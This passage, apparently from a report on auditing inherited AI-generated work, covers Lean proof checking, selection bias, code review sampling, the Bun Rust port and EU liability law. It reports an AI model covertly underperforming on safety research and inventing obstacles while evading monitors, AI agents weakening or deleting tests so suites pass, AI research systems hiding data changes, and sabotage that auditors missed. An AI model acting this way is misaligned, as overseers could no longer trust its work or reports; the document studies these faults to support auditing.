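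About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier, smaller release in August, for which the company's model formalized the argument for every result. A team therefore has to check each manuscript separately, and an expert has to read those without code, as with any other paper.

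### What a proof checker guarantees

A formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how AI has changed the work of producing one. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

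The process has three steps:

1. A person or a model writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using definitions from a library.
2. A person or a model writes a proof of that statement.
3. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms.

Nobody has to trust or even read the second step, because the kernel rejects the proof if a model makes a sign error there. This is why the artifact view suits proofs so well.

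The first step has no such protection. The Lean manual calls the check meaningful if the reader believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning and trusts the imported libraries. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

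A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody corrected the problem with zero but also added the condition that *c* is smaller than *a*. Then *cⁿ* is smaller than *aⁿ*, so it can't equal *aⁿ* + *bⁿ*, and the proof takes one line. The kernel would accept it, and a careless reader might think that Lean had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

OpenAI's release has a more ordinary mismatch between paper and code. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The corollary is impressive, but a team that needs the full conjecture would still have to check the rest of the proof by hand.

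Someone who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements easily, but it is harder when the formal statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification.

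According to Xena, the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, which is a complete list. If one group were defined wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. This argument doesn't rule out a statement that is too weak, like the version of Fermat's theorem with the extra condition.

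Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* covers whether the project compiles without errors, whether the build includes the file containing the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. The last check matters because an author can add an axiom that asserts the result.

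The Lean manual recommends a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, which it says include "unaligned AI". Someone writes the theorem's statement in a trusted environment and leaves the proof blank, and comparator checks the submitted proof against that statement. An inheriting team could do this for any theorem it depends on, if someone on the team can state it correctly.

The kernel could contain a bug that lets a false proof through. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several independent checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner has written a formally verified checker, which mathematicians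 used in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If several checkers accept a proof, a false proof is much less likely than a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

### What rerunning a script can show

No program can check the hospital's spreadsheet the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. The team can run the script, but the results don't quite match. Somebody may have changed the data or the script, or updated a software library, or the script may use random numbers without a fixed seed. The team could restore the old library versions and try earlier commits until the numbers agree.

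If they do agree, the team will know where the three-point lead came from but not whether it is real. Suppose the engineers had asked their assistant to try ten variations on the old method, none of them any better than the original. Each is truly right 70% of the time, and the assistant tests each on 500 past cases. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.0 percentage points.

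If the ten scores vary independently, the best of them will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.2 points, above the true score. Picking the best score would therefore produce a lead like the one in the spreadsheet even if there were no real difference. The script might contain only the winning variation, and it would still run without errors.

### Tests of two AI scientist systems

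AI systems that run whole research projects can make this mistake unprompted. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can both go from a research question to a finished paper without human help.

Luo and colleagues invented a task that couldn't have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item is a row of colored shapes that is accepted or rejected under a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because they controlled the rules and the data, they could test for four faults separately.

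One problem Luo and colleagues tested for was data leakage, where a system uses the test answers while developing its method. They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that has learned the true rule perfectly should then score about 80% or 70%, because it will disagree with the flipped labels. A system that scores clearly higher has probably seen the answers. Neither system scored clearly higher.

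Both systems also occasionally generated their own data, or used only part of the data they had been given, and left this out of their papers, so a reader couldn't have detected it. A score on an easier substitute dataset is weak evidence of performance on the original task. The hospital's equivalent would be a script that silently drops patients with incomplete notes, who may be the hardest to forecast.

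Luo and colleagues tested how the systems chose benchmarks by asking them to pick four of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, each with a random name and the best previous score. The systems tended to pick the easy datasets, which had high previous scores, or the first few on the list. Their choice of metric, the measure of success, was also arbitrary. It could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the metrics, and sometimes a system replaced the metric the user had asked for. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems chose metrics to flatter their results.

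The most serious fault was in how the systems selected experiments to report. Both had an internal scoring step that had access to results on the test data, and it favoured experiments that did well there even when their training or validation results were weak. This is the same error as choosing the best of ten variations, but it is built into the system, so it could affect every paper the system writes.

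### What an auditor needs to see

Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit the research for these faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the trace logs and code. The logs helped most with faults in choosing benchmarks, metrics and results, while the code showed where experiments didn't do what the paper described. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both the logs and the code for AI-generated research.

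This supports the recording view more directly than anything in the kernel dispute. The useful record here is an account of what the system tried and discarded, which a label saying that an AI wrote the paper doesn't provide. Even the better-informed auditor was wrong about a quarter of the time, though the auditor and the two systems date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

These faults came from systems doing careless research, not from attempts to deceive. In November 2026, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors with full records mostly could not tell deliberately corrupted research from sound research.

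When the logs are missing, as they are for the hospital's spreadsheet, the best check on a conclusion is often new data. The hospital team could leave both forecasting methods unchanged and compare them on patients admitted since the engineers left. Nobody could have chosen a method because it did well on those patients. If the methods' errors are unrelated and each is right about 70% of the time, the team would need about 1,900 cases to get a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference, which is half the claimed lead. It would need fewer if the methods tend to fail on the same patients. This may take a few months, but the team doesn't need to know who or what did the original work.

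### Results from a model that underperformed

An abandoned experiment is harder to check because there may be nothing to test on new data. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra had been underperforming on some AI safety research without telling its users. Staff had watched it drop working solutions and make up obstacles.

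OpenAI tested Astra on matched coding tasks that it presented either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work. Astra might reasonably have refused some of the tasks openly, such as training a model to evade monitoring. OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance, and the company didn't find the exact cause.

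For results already in use, the main consequence of underperformance is that a reported failure is weaker evidence against a method than it looked. Suppose a team thinks a safety method has a 50% chance of working, and a model making a full effort would get a working method to run 80% of the time. If the model reports failure, the chance that the method works falls to 17%. But if underperformance cuts the 80% to 50%, the same proportional drop as in OpenAI's test, the chance after a reported failure is still 33%, so a team that discarded the method would be twice as likely to have lost something useful.

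Positive results are safer to rely on if they include something a person can run, because working code works regardless of how much effort went into it. But some results that look positive depend on a search that found nothing. For example, "We tested the monitor and found no way round it" is reassuring only if the model tried hard to find one. A team that relies on such a statement should repeat the search with a different model, or with the task described in neutral terms, and see whether the result changes.

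OpenAI's finding gives the hospital team no particular reason to distrust its forecasting work, which isn't safety research. It matters much more to a team that has inherited a year of AI-run safety experiments. That team needs the exact model version and the prompts, which show how each task was framed. Corbet had this kind of finding in mind when he listed reasons to record which model helped with a kernel patch. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two framings, so the team couldn't tell which experiments to repeat from a record marked only "AI-assisted".

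## Auditing a large inheritance with limited time

Reading the hospital's 60,000 lines of code carefully would take one person about 200 hours. If the team's four members each read for two hours a day, they would need 25 working days, which is more than a month. They therefore have to choose which code to read, which to test automatically and which to leave unchecked.

### The cost of reading everything

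This estimate assumes a speed of 300 lines an hour. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, finished in 2006. Reviewers found fewer faults per line when they reviewed more than 200 to 400 lines at once or read faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. The article advises stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The data come from Smart Bear, which sells the review tool that Cisco used. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) recommends 200 lines an hour or less, a speed at which programmers found more than half of the faults in their own code. People reading a stranger's code may find fewer.

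Some inheritances are far larger. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the Zig version had 535,496 lines and that the port took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

| Code | Lines | Hours at 300 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
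|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's system | 60,000 | 200 | 300 |
| Bun in Zig | 535,496 | 1,785 | 2,677 |
| Bun in Rust | about 780,000 | 2,600 | 3,900 |

One person reading for two hours a day would need nearly four years to read the old version of Bun and more than five to read the new one. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take more than four hours to read.

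### How Sumner checked the Bun port

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which could run unchanged on both versions because they are in TypeScript. On Linux they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on all six platforms.

Two other instances of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. One reviewer caught new code that compiled and looked plausible but would free memory while another library was still using it. Sumner read a good deal of the Rust code beside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences.

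At least 19 faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig always runs the expression inside an `assert`, whereas Rust leaves a `debug_assert!` and everything inside it out of release builds. One of these expressions also did necessary work, so a feature for web developers worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in release builds. In another case, Claude had put in a number with a comment calling it a stand-in, and nobody replaced it. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long file names, down from 8.4 million. The hospital team could search its own code for comments like this in a few minutes.

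After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. The first stable version in Rust came out on August 20, according to Bun's release notes (2026).

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), objected that the same tests had let many bugs into the old version, and asked how passing them could justify trusting a million lines of "unreviewed slop". "Unreviewed" is an exaggeration, but the objection is otherwise fair. The tests show that the two versions behave alike in the situations they cover, but provide little evidence about any others. Kelley, whose relationship with Bun's team had soured, also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had fuzzed the old code, because team members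 had told him that they weren't fuzzing anything. Anyone who inherits a claim like this should ask for the fuzzer's logs.

### How much earlier reviewers may have covered

An approval is now weaker evidence that a change is sound than it used to be, so it is riskier for the hospital team to save time by skipping approved changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

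| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

About half of all pull requests had a human approval without a comment, both before and after, so a successor who trusts every approval will trust many that show no sign of careful reading. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so the reversal rate doesn't reflect the unnoticed problems that a successor inherits.

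Open-source projects are under similar strain. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line.

Later audits don't seem to make up for this. Cloudsmith, which sells software for managing artifacts, asked organisations how long they spend validating, auditing or securing AI-generated code. According to ITPro's *Developers are slacking on AI-generated code safety*, 31% spend ten hours a month or less, 58% spend at least 11 hours, and one in twenty don't audit it at all. Cloudsmith benefits if these figures cause alarm, but ten hours is only enough to read about 3,000 lines, and Claude wrote that many in under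 three minutes at the peak of the Bun port.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a share *p* of the files contain a serious fault. A randomly chosen file is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* files are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the team reads *n* files and finds no serious fault, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p* as long as this probability is at most 5%, which means that

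*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The 3/*n* rule for checking data labels is a shortcut for the same formula. If reviewers notice only a share *s* of the faulty files they read, *sp* replaces *p*.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean files needed if reviewers notice every serious fault | Clean files needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

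The last column is probably more accurate, given Kemerer and Paulk's result. The old version of Bun had 1,448 Zig files of about 370 lines each, so reading 598 of them would take roughly 740 hours.

The team has to define a "serious" fault before it starts. AgileConnection suggests expecting 20 to 30 faults per 1,000 lines even in mature code. An average Bun file would then contain at least seven, so no sample would be clean if every fault counted. The hospital team might count only faults that could produce a wrong bed total or expose patient data.

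Sampling saves less work in a small repository. If the hospital's code is in 300 files, a 1% fault rate means three bad files. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than three, the team would have to read 189 files and find no faults, even if it never missed one.

A sample can't rule out a single bad file in a repository of any size. A random sample of 299 of Bun's 1,448 files would have only a 21% chance of including any particular file. The team would have to read 95% of the files to have a 95% chance of reading the bad one, and would still have to recognise the fault. A deliberate fault is even harder to find, because somebody who plants a back door needs only one and can choose a form that reviewers tend to overlook.

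Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a different kind of audit, in which people explain their work to an examiner without help from AI. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues therefore recommend looking for warning signs when failures are rare, while still choosing some projects at random so that auditors can follow the trend.

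### An order of work

Suppose the hospital team can spare 80 hours before it has to start on the change. It might divide them like this:

| Step | Hours | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 6 | Forgotten scripts, unfamiliar packages, deleted tests | Faults inside a file |
| Ranking by consequence | 4 | The parts that could do the most harm | Harm that nobody thought of |
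| Automated analysis | 10 | Undefined names, packages with known security flaws | Formulas that are valid code but wrong |
| Comparison with a trusted older version | 20 | Unexpected changes in behaviour | Faults that both versions share |
| Random sample | 15 | Faults that are common outside the core | Rare or deliberate faults |
| Full verification of a small core | 25 | Most faults in the code that matters most | Anything outside the core |

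The inventory should include the tests and their history. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that AI agents sometimes make a failing test suite pass by deleting tests, weakening what they check, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. The team can find deleted tests in the Git history.

The benefit of an hour's audit depends on the chance of a serious fault, the harm it would do and the chance that the auditor will notice it. Xia and Miller estimate that AI origin raises the chance of a serious fault by about half, but a wrong bed total could easily do a thousand times as much harm as a wrong colour on a chart. Items should therefore usually be ranked by potential harm, with AI origin as a tie-breaker. Build and deployment scripts belong near the top despite their length, because they run automatically and often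 have access to passwords and live systems.

Automated analysis is quick enough to run on everything, and it can sometimes narrow down what people need to read. Rust's compiler rules out several kinds of memory error except in code that the programmer has marked `unsafe`. In Bun, about 27,000 of 780,000 lines are unsafe. Reading only those lines would take 90 hours, compared with 2,600 for all the code. The actual time would be somewhat longer, because an unsafe line can depend on the code around it. This shortcut works only for memory errors, and it would not have revealed the faulty `debug_assert!`.

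A trusted older version is useful because people have had time to notice its faults. Prisma, a company that runs customers' software on Bun, used one script to compare two versions of it. Memory use on the old version passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing, while on the Rust version it peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds. The hospital team could run a year of admissions through both the current version and the last one from before the engineers began using the assistant, then investigate every difference.

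Next, the team could spend 15 hours reading a sample of about 22 files of 200 lines each. If it finds no serious faults, and would have noticed one, it can be fairly confident that fewer than one file in eight has a serious fault. That isn't very reassuring, but the team would almost certainly find out if a third of the files were bad.

The remaining 25 hours are for the core, which might be 1,500 lines that count beds and control access to patient records. Two people could each read all of it at 200 lines an hour, which would leave ten hours to write tests by hand from real cases. For a short calculation, they might also write a formal proof and check it with a proof checker. At the end, someone on the team should be able to explain the core without asking an AI model. Bodkin and colleagues suggest allowing two months for this when the expert on an important system has left.

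### How well AI auditors find faults

AI auditors are cheap. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), RepoAudit, a tool that follows data through a whole repository, cost about $2.54 per project, and 78.4% of its warnings were correct. That percentage doesn't show how many faults the tool missed.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of error. In November, three Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The models could run code and had a description of the problem each change was meant to solve.

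| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and effort settings, the AI reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong changes (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%). About 17% of the Django changes that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, around half of the rejections would be right, and an accepted change would still have an 11% chance of being wrong. An AI reviewer like this is therefore more useful for choosing what people should read than for approving code. A review by Opus cost about nine cents on average, so a team can afford to have it review everything.

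These results may understate the reviewers' ability, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the problem description may not have required what the stricter test checked. However, an inheriting team often has no description at all. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI to review code before it is added to a project.

Public records can't show how accurate AI reviewers are, because they contain the reviewers' comments but not the right answers. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes testing reviewers on planted faults, and an inheriting team could do this on a small scale. Suppose the hospital team plants 20 faults in a copy of its code and an AI auditor finds 12. The team can then estimate that the auditor catches about 60% of such faults, with a plausible range of 36% to 81%. It may catch a smaller share of real faults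 if the planted ones are more obvious.

### Shared blind spots

A second AI auditor adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose each of two auditors misses a share *m* of the faults, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each misses 45%, as Opus did at high effort, both miss 20% when *ρ* is 0, 33% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is 1. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and a reviewer from the same model family are likely to make related errors because they share a design and training data. Without an outside description of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

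The model that wrote the code can still catch many of its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review the security of 89 of their own programs, all of which a formal tool had proved vulnerable. The models identified 70 (79%) as vulnerable, but a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

In October, Song tested in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) whether a second review finds more errors when a different model does it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude, then had Claude and models from two other companies look for them. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a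 better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than Claude.

Models from different companies also share some errors. Song cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike.

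Shared blind spots can also mislead a team about how many faults remain. If one model finds 30 faults, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two lists contain 36 different faults, so about four should be left. This assumes that the models find faults independently. If there are another 20 faults that neither model can recognise, the estimate is still 40, but about 24 faults remain.

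Knowing which model wrote the code therefore helps somewhat, because the team can add a strong auditor from another company. Comparing forecasts with real admissions is probably better, because no model's blind spots affect a hospital's bed records.

### Auditing or rewriting

Sumner writes that rewrites have historically been "a terrible idea", and estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. It is now cheaper to have a model rewrite a large program than to have people read the result. The Bun port used about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices, plus Sumner's time. If a skilled reader costs $100 an hour, reading the old version would have cost about $179,000, and reading the new one would cost $260,000.

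That doesn't make rewriting cheaper than auditing, because somebody has to verify the new version too. If auditing the old code costs *A*, rewriting it costs *R* and verifying the new code costs *V*, a rewrite saves money only if

*R* + *V* < *A*.

AI has made *R* small. *V* is much smaller than *A* only if the team has something the previous owners lacked, such as a language that prevents a common kind of fault, or good tests derived from neither version. Bun's team had Rust's compiler and more than a million checks, and they knew the old code. Sumner also kept the translation close enough to the original that his colleagues could still navigate it.

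The hospital team has none of these advantages. If it asked a model to write tests based on the current code and then rewrite the code until they passed, it would only have a second unverified system. If the current formula counted discharged patients as still occupying beds, the new code would have to do the same to pass. Even Bun's port copied an old counting error from Zig. It also lost some behaviour users needed. The old code ignored a stray final byte in certain text files, while the Rust version crashed on it until Bun's team restored the old behaviour.

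An AI-maintained rewrite may also keep changing faster than anyone can audit it. Piirainen, a critical user, reported in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that around the time of Bun's August release, one bot had made about 15,800 commits in a month and Sumner had made 790. If a team had taken over Bun then and spent a month auditing it, the audit would have been out of date by the time they finished.

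Rewriting makes more sense for small parts whose purpose somebody can state independently. The hospital's staff can explain when a bed counts as occupied. The team could turn their explanation into 30 test cases, replace the 200 lines that do the counting, and read the new version in an hour. It can delete the dead files and abandoned scripts that turn up in the inventory without auditing or rewriting them.

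## Responsibility for inherited work, and the rules for safety-critical software

Suppose the hospital's forecasting system counts discharged patients as still occupying beds, and the team hasn't yet audited that formula. The system reports that the hospital is full, so staff send an ambulance to another hospital 40 minutes away, and the patient gets worse on the way. An engineer who has since left accepted the formula from an AI assistant two years ago. The four people who now run the system work for a company that sells it to several hospitals.

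Philosophers since Aristotle have generally held that people are responsible for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. When work is handed over, the knowledge and the control tend to end up with different people.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the fault | Control over the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who accepted the formula | Could have tested it at the time | None since leaving |
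| The team that runs the system | None yet, but it knows that large parts are unchecked | Can fix the formula or switch the forecast off |
| The company that sells the system | Could have kept records and paid for an audit | Decides what to release and how much time the team gets |
| The maker of the AI assistant | Knows what mistakes its model tends to make, but not about this one | Can improve the model or warn customers, but can't change this system |

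If the engineer skipped a test that would have taken ten minutes, they deserve some blame, even after leaving the company. But blaming them doesn't fix the formula, and relying on a sign-off like the kernel's has the same weakness. The blame may also be unfair if the company expected the engineer to approve thousands of lines a day. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled.

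The current team controls the inherited work without knowing whether it is sound. That is a good excuse in the first week but a poor one after six months, because by then the team has chosen not to look. A team that can't check everything can at least give the company a written list of what it left unchecked, so that the people who set the budget know about the risk and can act on it.

The company is the strongest candidate for responsibility because it had some control at every stage. It could reply that it knew only what its engineers knew and lost that knowledge when they left, but it decided whether to keep the transcripts and ask for handover notes. The case against the tool maker is strongest for a systematic fault. If the maker learned that one version of its model often miscounted dates and told nobody, it had knowledge its customers lacked and could easily have warned them. The case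 is much weaker for a single wrong formula from a tool that everyone knows makes mistakes.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU law also puts most of the responsibility on the company and gives little weight to what the company knew. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took care. It expressly includes software, whether installed or used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that start date, which had been a day later. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

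A directive binds companies mainly through the national laws that put it into effect, and some of these are late. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post for small businesses. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania among the first countries to finish.

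A person who claims compensation has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, whether a person or a model wrote its code. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, not just that it was unaware of the defect. This defence would fail for the bed count, because a simple test would have found the fault. It might succeed for a trait that a model acquired through subliminal learning, if no existing audit could have found it.

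Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or loss of data that they don't use for work. The patient in the ambulance could claim, but would have to show that the wrong count led to the injury, even though hospital staff made the decision. The hospital couldn't use the Directive to recover lost income and would have to rely on its contract or other national law.

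Who counts as the manufacturer depends on how the software changed hands:

| What happened | Who counts as a manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The engineers left, and the company still sells the software | The company, as before |
| Another company sells the software under its own name | That company |
| Another company substantially changes the software, outside the original maker's control, and supplies it | The company that made the change |
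| A company builds a volunteer project's open-source component into a product it sells | The company, but not the volunteers |
| A business develops software for its own use | That business |

The last row complicates the common advice, which Januschewsky gives to small firms, that using software only internally doesn't make them manufacturers. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the first use of a product in a business can bring it under the rules. The advice seems right for an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot, but a firm that runs tools its staff built with an AI assistant shouldn't assume that it is exempt.

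A change is substantial if it alters the product's purpose or performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Changing a chart's colour, for example, wouldn't be substantial. National or EU safety rules can set a different test. If the change the hospital wants by the end of December lets the system divert ambulances automatically, the result would probably count as a new product under the new rules.

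A company that substantially changes someone else's product isn't liable for damage from a part that its change didn't affect, but it has to prove this. An inheriting company should therefore keep an exact copy of the software as it received it, which takes a minute in Git. That copy could be more useful in court than any label identifying the code as AI-generated.

The Directive also gives companies a reason to keep trace logs. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence that it holds. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Deleting the logs to avoid disclosure would be risky, because a court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if proof would be excessively difficult for the claimant and the defect or link is likely. The company could try to rebut the presumption, but it would have deleted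 its best evidence. Liability generally lasts ten years after a product reaches the market, and up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Few engineers stay at a company that long, and some of the transcripts behind Extractor disappeared after 30 days.

It is less clear when the maker of a coding assistant would be liable. The Directive treats AI providers as manufacturers of their AI systems, so an injured person could argue that the assistant itself was defective. But the hospital's system contains some of the assistant's code, not the assistant itself, and the Directive doesn't directly address that situation. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for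 new ones, while the centre-right said that the AI Act was enough.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties that apply before anyone is hurt. A manufacturer that builds in a component from somebody else has to exercise "due diligence" so that the component doesn't compromise the product's security. This includes free open-source components. Depending on the risk, the manufacturer might:

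- check that the component has a CE mark, which indicates that its maker declares it meets EU requirements;
- look at its history of security updates;
- search public databases for known vulnerabilities;
- run additional security tests.

None of these checks concerns whether AI wrote the component. They also suit a popular library better than a module a contractor wrote for one customer. That module may have no CE mark and no update history, and it won't be in a vulnerability database, because nobody outside the company has examined it. The team would have to rely on its own tests.

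Code from the company's own AI assistant probably doesn't count as a third-party component under the Act, but the manufacturer has to make the whole product secure either way. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to treat all non-trivial AI output as third-party material, and to scan and review it accordingly.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component has to fix it, tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. Teams that inherit code often patch their own copy of a library and tell nobody. The Act will no longer allow this for products it covers.

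Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. Most other duties, including due diligence, apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

The Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, and it is fairly lenient towards successors. As summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer, but if the change doesn't affect the security of the whole product, they have duties only for the modified parts. Someone who substantially modifies a product from before the deadline doesn't have to bring all of it up to the new standard. Contributors who don't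 control an open-source project's releases aren't responsible for its compliance.

The two laws cover different products. If the company runs the forecasting system on its own servers and the hospital opens it in a browser, the system is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act but still within the Product Liability Directive. The Act also exempts medical devices, cars and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own security rules.

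### AI rewrites under a new licence

An inherited component can also be a legal problem even if it works perfectly. Chardet, a widely used Python library, guesses the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim wrote it and released version 1.0 in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same licence terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for more than 12 years, used Claude to rewrite it in about five days. In early March 2026 he released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy* that the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library.

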